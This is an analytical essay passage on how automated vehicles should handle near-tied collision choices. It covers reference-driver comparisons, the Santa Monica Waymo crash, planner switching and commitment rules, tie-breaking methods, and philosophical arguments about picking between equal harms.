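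### Comparing the car with a careful driver

One way to decide how far back to look, and how much caution to demand, is to ask what a good human driver would have done. British law already uses such a standard. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Ethics of automated vehicles* that a person drives without due care if their driving falls below what one would expect of "a competent and careful driver". They also quote the British Highway Code, which calls the speed limit an absolute maximum and warns that driving at that speed is not safe in all conditions, so a driver who keeps to the limit can still be careless.

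UN Regulation 157, the international approval rule for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, models a competent and careful driver who takes 0.4 s to judge a risk and another 0.75 s to start braking. If the model driver could have prevented a collision, the automated car has to prevent it too. According to *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025), such UN reference models cover these situations: another vehicle cuts in, a vehicle ahead pulls out of the lane, or the vehicle in front slows down. The paper calls these cases ethically straightforward because everyone involved gains if the car avoids the crash. The models were not made for situations in which the car has to choose between two pedestrians.

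Their reaction time is still useful for a rough comparison. In the table, a human driver takes 1.15 s to react and, for simplicity, has the same brakes as the narrow-street car.

| Driver | Speed | Distance needed to stop | Result with the adults 15 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated car | 50 km/h | 17.9 m | Hits at 23 km/h |
| Automated car | 45 km/h | 14.9 m | Stops |
| Human | 50 km/h | 29.8 m | Hits at 50 km/h |
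| Human | 40 km/h | 21.6 m | Hits at 35 km/h |
| Human | 30 km/h | 14.5 m | Stops |

The automated car at 50 km/h does better than a human driver at 50 km/h, or even at 40 km/h. The maker could truthfully publicize this result, but a human who had slowed to 30 km/h because of the parked vans would have hurt nobody. The result depends on whether the hypothetical human driver starts at the car's speed or chooses their own. A comparison that fixes the speed leaves out the choice of speed, which is the decision most in need of review.

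Waymo has developed several driver models. One, called NIEON ("Non-Impaired driver with Eyes ON the conflict"), estimates when an attentive and sober person would react to a threat (Waymo, 2026). Its newer model, the Reference Driver or ReD, also simulates whether that person would then brake, swerve or do both. Waymo says ReD can represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict entirely. A reviewer of the narrow-street case would need a model that can do this.

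Waymo carried out the research behind ReD with the Dutch university TU Delft and published it in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström et al., 2026) describes a simulated driver who continually predicts how the scene will develop and expects others to follow the rules until there is evidence that they won't. When events depart from what the driver wants and expects, a measure of surprise builds up, and once it passes a threshold the driver makes a new plan. In one simulated run, a car ahead brakes suddenly and the driver takes 1.4 s to respond: 0.6 s to notice, 0.6 s to abandon the old plan and 0.2 s to move from one pedal to the other.

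In the most relevant scenario, an oncoming car drifts head-on into the driver's lane. Most people who faced this in a driving simulator at the University of Leeds crashed. The computer-simulated driver crashed in 82.3% of runs, partly because it predicted that the other car would return to its lane and partly because it could evaluate only a limited number of plans. When the researchers let it evaluate ten times as many, its collision rate fell to 51.6%. So at least some of the crashes were physically avoidable, although most people would not have avoided them. An automated car that crashed there would have done no worse than most people, but the accident could not be called strictly unavoidable.

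These results have limits. Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand to fit human behaviour in two of their three scenarios, then tested it unchanged on the third, where another car fails to give way at a junction. All three scenarios involve conflicts between vehicles, and none includes a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. Four of the seven authors work for Waymo, which uses ReD to assess its own cars. But Waymo has released the research code for academic use, so others can check how the model behaves.

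### The collision in Santa Monica

A real case raised the same questions on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car without a passenger hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) is the most detailed official account and gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents. The collision happened at about 8:30 in the morning, in dry, clear weather. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane at a stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth, went round the front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

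Waymo defended its car by comparing it with a modelled human driver. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), the company said the car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Using its "peer-reviewed model", Waymo estimated that a fully attentive human would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The model was presumably NIEON, since the paper on the newer model had not yet come out. If the figures are right, the car's quick reaction probably spared her a worse injury.

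But the comparison seems to start the human driver at 17 mph too, so it doesn't test whether 17 mph was a sensible speed. According to the NTSB, the crash happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph stretch. A car at 17 mph covers 40 feet in 1.6 s, so the Waymo had left the slower stretch roughly two seconds before the impact. It was within the limit, but it was passing a line of cars from which parents were dropping off children.

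Waymo's own figures suggest that the car would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been going about 2 mph slower. Steady braking over a given distance takes the same amount off the square of the speed, whatever the starting speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes off 253 (289 minus 36), which is more than the square of 15 (225), so the same braking would have stopped the car from 15 mph. This rough estimate uses approximate speeds and assumes that the girl appeared at the same distance and that the car braked equally hard. It does not show that the car had a bug, because the 15 mph limit no longer applied where it hit her.

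The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, is also looking at the earlier decision. It opened an investigation five days after the crash. According to its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency is examining whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, and how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones. NHTSA also asked Waymo to describe how it maps those zones and works out their speed limits.

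Neither body has published a conclusion. The NTSB's preliminary findings do not determine the probable cause. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a later Reuters report about a different problem, mentions the Santa Monica investigation but gives no outcome.

### How often real dilemmas occur

The girl in Santa Monica was the only person in the car's path, so that case was not a dilemma either. Real choices between victims are hard to find in the crash records. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examines 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, taken from Waymo's reports to the regulator for mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026. It estimates that the cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time.

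| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Another road user ran into a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Nobody hit the Waymo, but it was near or involved in the events | 2 |
| Fault mixed or unclear | 4 |

In 24 of the 48 rear-end crashes, the Waymo was standing at a stop sign or a red light. These crashes closely resemble Goodall's example of the car boxed in at a light, and they support his reply to the engineers. They involve no dilemma, though, because a stationary car surrounded by traffic has no options to choose between. Also, not every rear-end crash counts as unavoidable. Reed and colleagues cite a later study by Goodall in which automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind, probably in part because of when and where they stopped.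 Understanding AI found a couple of cases in which the Waymo may have braked for no reason.

Santa Monica is one of the four unclear cases. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager got out of a Waymo traveling at 35 mph, which braked hard but ran over his foot at 4 mph. In Palo Alto, a cyclist entered the crossing against a red light and rode into a Waymo that had stopped there to let him pass. The case closest to a dilemma happened in Phoenix, where a Waymo braked and changed lanes for a dog and another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo. Even that choice was between a dog and the risk of a collision, not between one person and another.

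A simulation supports the same conclusion as the crash reports, though it tests something narrower. Reed and colleagues describe a study, published by Waymo itself, in which the company reconstructed 72 fatal crashes and replaced the human driver whose manoeuvre had led to each one with its own system. None of the deaths occurred in the simulation. This is evidence that the system would not make those drivers' mistakes, but the study did not address Goodall's problem of what happens to the automated car when someone else makes them.

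The absence of dilemmas from 100 million miles also does not rule out a large number of them nationwide. When an event has not occurred in N miles, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 3 in N, which here means 3 per 100 million miles. Goodall puts American driving at 4.8 trillion kilometres a year, or about 3 trillion miles. If every car in the country were automated, the crash reports would therefore be compatible with anything from no dilemmas to about 90,000 a year. The true number is probably far lower, but these data are not enough to show that.

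Crash reports are also a poor source for finding ties, because they rarely describe what else the car could have done. Cases in which the car picked one of two bad options and the person jumped clear are not counted, because nobody was hurt. The operator also writes the reports, so it has some control over how much readers learn about the seconds before impact.

Suryana and colleagues turn from such rare choices to everyday trade-offs. For example, a car approaching a pedestrian crossing with a poor view must either slow down and hold up traffic or keep its speed and accept more risk. An automated car may make that choice hundreds of times a day. Unlike ties, these choices produce plenty of data, so a regulator could use ordinary driving logs to check how fast a maker's cars pass parked vans, without waiting for a pedestrian to step out from behind one.

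## How a driving system ends up choosing arbitrarily

The narrow-street car chooses between the two adults repeatedly, computing a new path about every tenth of a second until the impact. Each new path can contradict the one before, so the car may start towards one side and then turn back, which could not happen if it chose only once. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, objects to trolley cases partly because they present a single choice with known results, whereas a car makes a series of decisions from uncertain predictions.

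### From candidate paths to a score

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner with published code. The planner generates many candidate paths from the car's current state and estimates the risk each path poses to each road user. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity, so that it still has a path to follow when all of them carry too much risk. It then scores the paths in the best level available. When no path is valid, the score counts only risk, not comfort or travel time. The planner follows the path with the lowest score for one time step, then starts again.

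Goodall's expected-harm formula, f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x|X), is enough to score the paths in the narrow street. All figures in this table are invented.

| Outcome | Severity | Probability if the car goes left | Probability if the car goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adult escapes unhurt | 0 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Minor injury | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Serious injury | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Death | 1 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
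| Expected harm | | 0.31 | 0.30 |

Going straight would score about 0.61 because the car would hit both adults. The right-hand path beats the left by only 0.01, so the two are nearly tied if each score has an error of 0.05.

Better sensors would not fully settle the order of the options, because it also depends on the severity ratings. If the maker had rated a serious injury at 0.3 instead of 0.5, left would score 0.218 and right 0.220, and the car would go left. Nobody can measure the correct rating, so a reviewer should check whether the order stays the same under other reasonable values. The rating matters even at low speeds, such as the narrow-street car's impact speed of about 23 km/h. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) cites a British sample of 108 pedestrian collisions in which a third of the severe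 injuries happened at impact speeds below 30 km/h.

### Thirteen plans before the impact

The car reaches the adults about 1.37 s after they step out, which leaves time for 13 planning cycles of 0.1 s. It starts to respond after 0.3 s, so it has roughly one second to brake and steer. If the errors in the scores are random and independent, with a standard deviation of 0.05, there is a 44% chance in any one cycle that left gets the lower score, even though right is slightly better. The planner would change sides about six times in 13 cycles, with about a 1 in 2,000 chance of never changing.

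Each change of side wastes time the car needs to avoid a collision. If the car can accelerate sideways at only 1 m/s², because hard braking uses up most of the tyres' grip, it needs a full second to move half a metre, roughly the distance required to miss one of the adults. Steering right throughout is just enough, but a car that alternates between right and left in every cycle ends up about 5 cm from its original line and hits both adults. A real planner would probably change sides less often, because the same sensors track the same people and their errors tend to persist from one cycle to the next. But even a single change halfway through leaves the car only 25 cm to one side, which is not enough.

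Which adult the car hits may be arbitrary, but failing to commit to a choice is a bug. The specification requires the car to hit as few people as possible, and the planner scored going straight on as the worst option in every cycle. The mistake lies in how the software gets from one plan to the next, not in any single plan, so an investigator who looks only at the last plan before the impact would miss it.

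This bug is also easy to miss in a simulation. Pickering and Burnham simulate a steering controller that chooses between a rigid barrier and a group of pedestrians, always taking the path with the lowest predicted injury severity. They assume that the steering angle stays constant throughout the manoeuvre, which is reasonable for comparing injuries but prevents the simulated car from switching back and forth between paths. A tester who wants to find the bug has to let the planner replan, place two identical figures at the same distance, add realistic sensor noise, and count the runs in which the car hits both.

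### Buridan's Principle

Engineers can make indecision very rare, but the computer scientist Leslie Lamport argues in *Buridan's Principle* (1984) that they can never rule it out. He argues that no device can guarantee a choice between separate options within a fixed time if the choice depends on something that varies continuously, such as a distance. He named the principle after a problem associated with the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, in which a donkey starves halfway between two equal bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

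The proof assumes only that a physical system's later state depends continuously on its starting state, with no sudden jumps. The bales are at positions 0 and 1, and the donkey can start anywhere from 0 to 1. If it starts at either bale, it is still there an hour later. As the starting point moves from 0 to 1, the position after an hour has to pass through every value in between, so for some starting points the donkey has reached neither bale. The same is true after a day or a month.

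Lamport applies this to a driver approaching a tree in the middle of the road. If the driver keeps up speed, the car will hit the tree from some starting positions. If the driver can stop first, the car never hits the tree, though it may stand in front of it for a long time. The narrow-street car has no room to stop, so it is like the car that keeps up speed, and hitting both adults corresponds to hitting the tree.

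Most people who hear of the principle suggest a way to avoid it, and Lamport answers the common suggestions. One is to give a driver who cannot decide a default action. But the driver then has to decide whether the case is undecidable, and that decision has borderline cases too. Another is to rely on noise, since random vibrations would soon knock a ball off a knife edge. Lamport replies that vibrations can also keep up a ball that was about to fall. Compromise works for someone who can't choose between two flavours of ice cream and takes half of each, but it is the worst option for a car that must go left or right.

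Buridan's Principle excuses a dithering car less than it may seem to. Lamport explains that a computer normally decides from stored bits, whose voltages lie in one of two separate ranges, so it can compare 0.31 with 0.30 as quickly as 0.9 with 0.1. Indecision can arise when the computer reads a signal from an outside device while the signal is changing. Chip designers allow a little extra time for the decision, because the probability of still having none falls exponentially as time passes, and they get it far below the probability of other failures. The narrow-street planner reaches a decision in every cycle and then reopens it, so its dithering is a software fault, not a consequence of the principle. A maker that cites the principle after a crash should have to say how likely indecision was in its system and what it did to reduce that probability.

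### Making the car commit

A commitment rule makes the planner keep its current side unless the other becomes better by some margin. The margin has to be large compared with the error in the scores. With the invented figures, a car that has started left and uses a margin of 0.10, twice the error, would still change sides at least once in about 70% of cases. A margin of 0.20 reduces this to about 4%. With the 0.20 margin, if the adult on the right jumps clear and the right-hand score falls to 0.05, the difference of 0.26 exceeds the margin and the planner will usually switch. If the score falls only to 0.15, the planner will often stay on the worse side. An engineer who sets the margin is therefore deciding how much real improvement to ignore to keep the car on a steady course.

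The two sides differ so little that the car gains far more from committing early than from waiting for better data to choose well. The planner could average its first three estimates without delaying the car's response, because the car cannot respond during that time anyway, but this would only lower the chance of picking the slightly worse side from 44% to 40%.

The car should brake at once, while the planner is still choosing where to steer, because every sensible path here includes braking. Andrew Chatham recommended braking in lane as the default for almost any emergency. That would remove the choice between left and right, but the car in the narrow street would then hit both adults. A more careful default would be to brake in lane unless that path is clearly the worst. In that case, the car would steer to a preset side if the planner had not chosen one by a fixed deadline. The maker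 would then have to decide which side to preset.

### List order, random draw or written rule

Many programs that look for the lowest score keep the first option they check and replace it only if a later one scores lower. In an exact tie, such a program takes whichever path came first in the list, even if nobody intended that. The alternatives are to choose at random or to write a rule, for example that the car should steer towards the side with more free space behind the person, in case the person falls back.

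| | List order | Random draw | Written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Good, if the list always forms in the same order | Good only if the car logs the draw | Good |
| Bias across a fleet | Favours the same side every time | None on average, if each car draws independently | Favours whatever the rule favours, openly |
| Ease of investigation | Poor, since the reason may appear in no document | Good with a log; without one, a draw looks like a malfunction | Good, since anyone can compare the crash with the text |

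Whether investigators can repeat an arbitrary choice depends on how the system makes it. If several processors generate the candidate paths in parallel, the order of the list may depend on which one finishes first, so a replay may not reproduce the choice made in the crash. A random draw usually comes from a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence of apparently random values, so an investigator can reproduce the draw exactly if the car stores the seed. But if every car in the fleet starts with the same seed, the cars may all make the same choice in their first tie, so their draws are not independent.

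A fixed order does no extra harm in a single crash, but over many crashes it becomes a pattern. Suppose that a national fleet meets 200 exact ties and every planner lists the right-hand path first. All 200 victims will then have been on the car's right. Independent draws would normally put between 86 and 114 of them there. In countries that drive on the right, that is the side nearer the pavement, so the victims would include more people who had just left a bus or a parked car. Each crash report would describe a car that had two equally bad options and took one of them. The pattern would show only when someone compared the reports, though it would not take many. Ten independent draws in a row come out on the same side only once in 512 attempts. Goodall warns of a similar problem with self-protection, which a maker could hide in a neural network and which outsiders might discover only from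 long-term crash trends. (Whether a draw is also fairer to the people in the road is a moral question, separate from the engineering.)

For near ties, the tie-breaking rule may never apply. A planner that calculates to many decimal places hardly ever produces two equal scores, so sensor noise determines the choice instead. That noise can also be biased. If a badly calibrated sensor makes every left-hand score 0.02 too high, the car in the example goes right in about 66% of first plans instead of 56%. A maker that wants its written rule to govern near ties has to program the planner to treat scores within a certain distance of each other as equal. But with three or more candidates, the result can then depend on which pair the planner compares first, so list order can affect the choice again. With a tolerance of 0.10, for example, a score of 0.30 counts as equal to 0.38, and 0.38 counts as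 equal to 0.46, but 0.30 does not count as equal to 0.46.

### Equal and incomparable outcomes

A single score also hides the difference between options that are equally bad and options that nobody has ranked. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars, describe how the company specified its cars' behavior using a method that preserves this difference. Each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it, such as by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A rulebook is a set of such rules with priorities between some of them. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule that it violates more, there is a higher-priority rule that it violates less.

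Two outcomes are equivalent if they score the same on every rule, and incomparable if neither is at least as good as the other. In an example from Censi and colleagues, a car can pass close to an obstacle within its lane or cross the lane boundary to leave more room. Neither path is better until someone ranks clearance against lane keeping. Censi and colleagues regard this as useful freedom for developers, who can add priorities later until the planner has a complete order.

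The distinction helps with the narrow street because the two kinds of case need different solutions. An incomparable pair, such as the head-on collision and the swerve towards the pavement that Robinson and colleagues imagined, requires a decision about priorities. If the two adults are equivalent, they score the same on every rule, so changing the priorities will not separate them and a new rule is needed. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule below all the others never reverses an existing ranking. A tie-breaking rule is therefore safe at the bottom of the rulebook, where it applies only when the options tie on every more important rule.

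Near ties still cause trouble. If two options have harm scores of 0.31 and 0.30, the system chooses the second under the harm rule and never applies the rules below it. Rounding harm scores to the nearest tenth would make these two equal, but it would also separate 0.349 from 0.351.

In an experiment with nuTonomy's research car, Censi and colleagues fed the planner two fake vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, and moved slowly towards the car, which was travelling at 9.5 m/s. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner chose to swerve and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more distance to slow down. When the rulebook gave priority to avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there, which was driving against the traffic. Changing one priority,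 stated explicitly in the rulebook, changed which vehicle the car hit. The researchers had also limited braking to 3.5 m/s². At the narrow-street car's 7 m/s², the car would have stopped in about 6.5 m, so the collision was unavoidable only because of the limit.

The company's production software had about 15 rules at the time. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They also thought that engineers should not set the priorities that concern safety and liability.

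### A planner that distributes risk

Geisslinger and colleagues use a cost function instead of a ranking of rules. They define risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the estimated harm. Their planner estimates harm from mass, speed, angle and point of impact, using American crash data, and ignores age and sex. The cost function for a path combines four terms: the average risk to everyone, the differences in risk between people, the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, and a reduction in the weight given to the risk to road users who caused the danger.

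None of these terms breaks the tie in the narrow street, since the two adults differ in nothing that the formula counts. The term for differences in risk can, however, affect whether the car hits one person or two. The table applies the first two terms, equally weighted, to the invented risks of 0.31 and 0.30. (The greatest possible harm is nearly the same on all three paths.)

| Path | The car counts as a road user at no risk | Only the two adults count |
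|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.310 | 0.465 |
| Right | 0.300 | 0.450 |
| Straight on | 0.410 | 0.315 |

Geisslinger and colleagues count the car as a road user, and their formula then steers it right. If a robotaxi company excluded the car because an empty car cannot suffer, going straight would have the lowest cost, and a planner that followed the formula would drive into both adults. This happens because the formula assigns a lower cost to more equal risks, and going straight exposes the two adults to almost the same risk. This is a hand calculation, not a result from the published tests, but it shows why a reviewer should try a cost function on simple cases before trusting it with complicated ones.

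Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios and examined the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The risk to the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the risk to others was significantly lower under the ethical one, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. However, the total harm to pedestrians and cyclists in the accidents that occurred in the simulation was about the same under both planners, which the researchers attribute partly to the small number of accidents. They left the term for responsibility out of the tests because the other road users never reacted to the car. They set all the weights equal and leave it to society to choose better ones.

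Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, report that this planner started a debate in which critics objected that some of its principles can conflict. Their own objection is that it estimates risk only from the car's point of view. A cyclist in a blind spot may see the car while its driver doesn't know the cyclist is there, so each poses a different risk to the other. In 683 simulated scenarios, they compared a planner that minimised only the car's own risk with one that balanced it against the risk as other road users would estimate it. The balanced planner raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3%.

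An estimate like this could break some ties. If one adult in the narrow street is looking at the car and the other at a phone, the one who sees the car is more likely to jump clear. But Tolksdorf and colleagues had to set by hand how well others could predict the car, because models that estimate this are still at an early stage. Until such estimates are reliable, they would add another uncertain number to the score and perhaps create another near tie.

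### Learned planners

In all the planners described so far, an investigator can find the formula or list that determined the choice. An end-to-end planner, a neural network that turns camera images into a path, has no such formula or list.

Some of these networks produce only one path, which is risky in a tie. If half of the drivers in the training examples went left around an obstacle and half went right, a network trained to minimise average squared error will produce the path in the middle. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2025) mentions such in-between results as a danger of single-path planners. Newer networks score several candidate paths, and the car follows the highest-scoring one. This avoids the averaging but brings back the switching, because a different candidate can score highest in the next frame.

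Song, Jia and colleagues propose MomAD, a remedy that works like a commitment rule. The network produces 18 candidate paths, six for each of the commands left, right and straight on. MomAD finds the candidate closest to the path from the previous step, measuring closeness by the largest gap between the two paths. It combines that candidate with a memory of earlier plans, generates a new set of paths, and picks the one with the highest score. On recordings of 17 scenes with turns, its collision rate over six seconds was 26% lower than an earlier planner's, and its consecutive paths differed by about a third less. These figures come from comparing planned paths with recorded traffic, so nobody in the scenes could react to the car. In a separate simulation where the planner controlled the car, the success rate rose by up to 16.3%.

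Memory can also keep a planner on a path that it should abandon. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *MomADv2* that old plans mislead the network when the driving command changes, for instance from straight on to left. Their version ignores plans made under a different command and gives less weight to plans that no longer resemble the current candidates. Its average collision rate over six seconds was 15.6% lower than MomAD's. In the narrow street, the command would be "straight on" throughout, so only the check for resemblance could help if one of the adults jumped clear. The problem is the same as with the margin of 0.20, except that the network has learned part of the trade-off from data instead of an engineer setting it as a number. *MomWorld* (2026) carries the memory of past motion forward into a prediction of how the whole scene will develop.

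None of this research is meant to decide which of two people a car should hit. Roff points out that a network would need hundreds or thousands of examples to learn such a choice, and that someone would have to label the correct answer in each one. A true tie has no correct answer. If half the examples were labeled "left" and half "right", the network would learn nearly equal scores for the two, and noise would again determine the choice. If every example were labeled "left", the maker would have written a tie-breaking rule in a form that nobody could read.

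The simplest way for an investigator to test whether a network is biased toward one side is to feed it the recorded scene, then a mirror image, and compare the results. An unbiased network that steers left in the original should steer right in the mirror image. A network that steers left both times is biased toward the left, perhaps because the human drivers in its training data usually swerved that way. Retraining can create or remove this bias, so the investigator needs the exact version that was driving the car when it crashed.

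## Whether an arbitrary choice between equal harms is wrong

A planner that steers left in every tie hurts no more people than one that varies its choice. Anyone who objects to always steering left must therefore think that how a car chooses matters as well as the result. Some critics hold that no maker may let a car choose between people, whatever the method.

### Picking and choosing

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing in their 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing". According to Sunstein's summary in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when they decide for reasons, and they pick when they are indifferent between the options and take one anyway. A shopper who takes one of two identical soup cans is picking. This is rational because the shopper wants soup, has no reason to prefer the other can, and would otherwise go home without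 any.

The options need not be identical for people to pick between them. Pettigrew, in *Normal Rationality*, a review of Ullmann-Margalit's collected essays, notes that people also pick when they don't know how the options differ, or when the differences don't affect the options' value. Both situations occur in the narrow street. The two adults differ in ways, such as the colour of their coats, that give no reason to hit one rather than the other. In a near tie, there may be a relevant difference that the car cannot measure.

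Some philosophers have denied that real ties exist. Champagne (2015), in *Don't Be an Ass*, cites Spinoza, who thought it irrational to regard two options as truly equal, and Leibniz, who held that small unnoticed perceptions always favor one option. A modern version treats every tie as a lack of information, which suggests that the decider should collect more. Champagne replies that people always act on partial information and that there is no standard for when to stop collecting it. Engineers can act on the advice to collect more information when they design the sensors, but in the narrow street the distance leaves the planner about a second.

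Ullmann-Margalit called decisions of this kind "small", meaning that the person deciding has no preference between the options, and gave the example of choosing from a bowl of identical sweets. Although an injury is serious, a choice about who suffers it can be small in this sense without being callous, because a maker that cares a great deal about both adults, and cares about them equally, will have no preference between the two outcomes. A better objection to the comparison is that people, unlike sweets, have a claim to fairness. The argument from rationality shows that a car is not malfunctioning merely because it picks a side without a reason, but some methods of picking may still be unacceptable to the people in the road.

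According to Pettigrew, people who repeatedly face ties often make a second-order decision, which is a decision about how to decide. A shopper may resolve always to take the left-hand can, perhaps because that takes less effort than randomising. The presumption of innocence also settles ties, in criminal trials where the evidence is evenly balanced, but it has a moral basis. Society would rather acquit a guilty person than convict an innocent one, and it does not want individual judges or juries to break ties in a haphazard or discriminatory way. A carmaker's tie-breaking rule is also a second-order decision. The carmaker has no reason to prefer errors on the left to errors on the right, so only the second moral reason, avoiding haphazard or discriminatory choices, applies.

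### An equal chance for each person

That worry is one argument for drawing lots, and the philosopher John Taurek gave another in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He imagines that he owns a supply of a life-saving drug. One patient needs all of it to survive, and five others need a fifth each. Many people think he should save the five. Taurek would flip a coin, which gives each of the six a 50% chance, because he thinks this best expresses equal concern and respect for each person. He would flip it even with fifty people on one side. He argues that losses do not add up across people, because none of the five would lose more by dying than the one would.

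The narrow street case avoids the most disputed part of this argument because, with one adult on each side, people who count lives and people who refuse to count them can agree that the two have equal claims. Giving each adult an equal chance doesn't require the car to consider going straight on, since that would hit both and spare nobody. If a third pedestrian stood on the right, the two groups would disagree. A planner that minimises expected injuries would always go left, while Taurek would give the person on the left an even chance. Kauppinen supports the planner's choice in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, since he thinks that a driver who must hit either one innocent person or three should steer towards the one.

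Taurek's argument is about a rescue, whereas a car does the harm itself. The two cases are more alike than they seem, because the car is already heading for both adults, and steering left in effect rescues the one on the right. But Taurek lets the owner of the drug give all of it to a friend, and that owner did not make the patients ill. A maker whose car created the danger could hardly claim the same freedom to favour its customers or staff.

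*What Would Taurek Do?* (Doggett, 2014) argues that Taurek says only that he would flip a coin, and that the many philosophers who read him as requiring rescuers to draw lots are mistaken. On Doggett's reading, a rescuer may save either side and may choose between them by any method that is not invidious. Saving the richest or the smartest would wrong the others, but a parent wrongs nobody by settling a dispute between children with a counting rhyme, or even in favour of the child with the largest pancreas. By that test, it is not wrong in a single crash for a planner to take whichever path happens to come first in its list.

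The philosopher John Broome gives a reason to prefer a random draw. He argues that fairness requires giving people with equal claims equal shares of a good. When the good cannot be divided, as with being spared by a car, the closest substitute is to give each person an equal chance of it.

A fixed rule for breaking ties between equal harms can deny some people an equal chance, depending on where they tend to be. Suppose every car in a fleet hits the person on its right. If everyone were on the right in half of the ties they were involved in, everyone would run the same risk as under a random draw. But someone who gets off a bus on that side every day might be on the right in 80% of theirs. The cars would then hit that person in 80% of those ties, compared with 50% under a draw, and the person would have no way of knowing about the higher risk.

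Stone, in *The Concept of Picking*, distinguishes picking from selection by a formal lottery, such as a coin toss. Letting sensor noise decide between equal harms is picking, because nobody has made sure that the chances are equal. A maker that wants a lottery has to build one, and the car must draw only once per emergency so that it does not waver.

### The objection that programmers had time to think

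A human driver who swerved left in the narrow street would probably be forgiven. Slaw's *Can a Self-Driving, Autonomous Car Really React in an Accident?* quotes Patrick Lin's explanation that people would see the swerve as a panicked reaction, without forethought or malice. But if a programmer instructs a car to make the same move, Lin says, it "looks more like premeditated homicide".

As Goodall also noted, the programmer acts long before the crash. According to Kauppinen, the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that this is an important difference from trolley cases. In a trolley case one person responds on the spot, whereas with automated cars people write general rules for situations that have not yet happened.

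Schraub (2025), in *Calculated Deaths*, is puzzled by the feeling behind the objection. A death caused by a programmed algorithm feels worse to him than one caused by a driver's thoughtless reflex, even though thinking about a life-or-death choice ought in theory to be better than not thinking about it. If chance made the driver's case easier to accept, a car that chose its victim at random should feel better too, but Schraub expects that it would not. He leaves the reason open and wonders whether anyone else shares his intuition.

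People may forgive the driver mainly because the driver could not decide in time, rather than because the outcome was due to chance. A random draw is as unpredictable as a reflex, but the maker who programmed it could have done something else. If this is right, a maker that adds a random-number generator to the planner cannot use the driver's excuse and needs a separate justification.

The maker can justify an arbitrary choice on the grounds that it used its time to look for a relevant difference between the two adults, found none, and adopted a method that favours neither. In a true tie neither side is right, and another year of thought would not change that, even if programmers have "all the time in the world to get it right", as Lin wrote in Wired in 2014. Forethought can still improve the policy for ties, and a maker can give reasons for its policy just as a legal system can for the presumption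 of innocence. Sunstein thinks that it sometimes makes sense even for government officials to pick arbitrarily. The word "premeditated" also fits badly, because someone who plans a murder wants a particular person dead, whereas a maker that programs a fair draw foresees that people will be hurt but has no preference about whom.

Critics can answer that leaving the choice to chance evades responsibility. They have a point when there are reasons to prefer one outcome over the other. In one of Lin's cases, which Robohub's *Autonomous car poll* (2014) put to its readers, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, but aiming at that rider penalises caution. People can argue for either choice, and a maker that draws lots has not addressed those arguments. Perhaps a draw is the fairest compromise between the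 two considerations, but the maker would have to defend it as a compromise rather than claim that there was nothing to weigh.

The charge is much weaker in the narrow street, where the maker had nothing comparable to weigh. A reviewer can check this by asking for the comparison the maker made before resorting to chance. The maker is still responsible for the fairness of the draw and for the speed that made it necessary. Lin does not rule out random choice. According to Slaw, he asks whether a random decision could still be better than a predetermined one designed to minimise harm. The abstract of his talk, published by ASU College of Law (2011), lists a random-number generator among the novel solutions for "morally fraught decisions".

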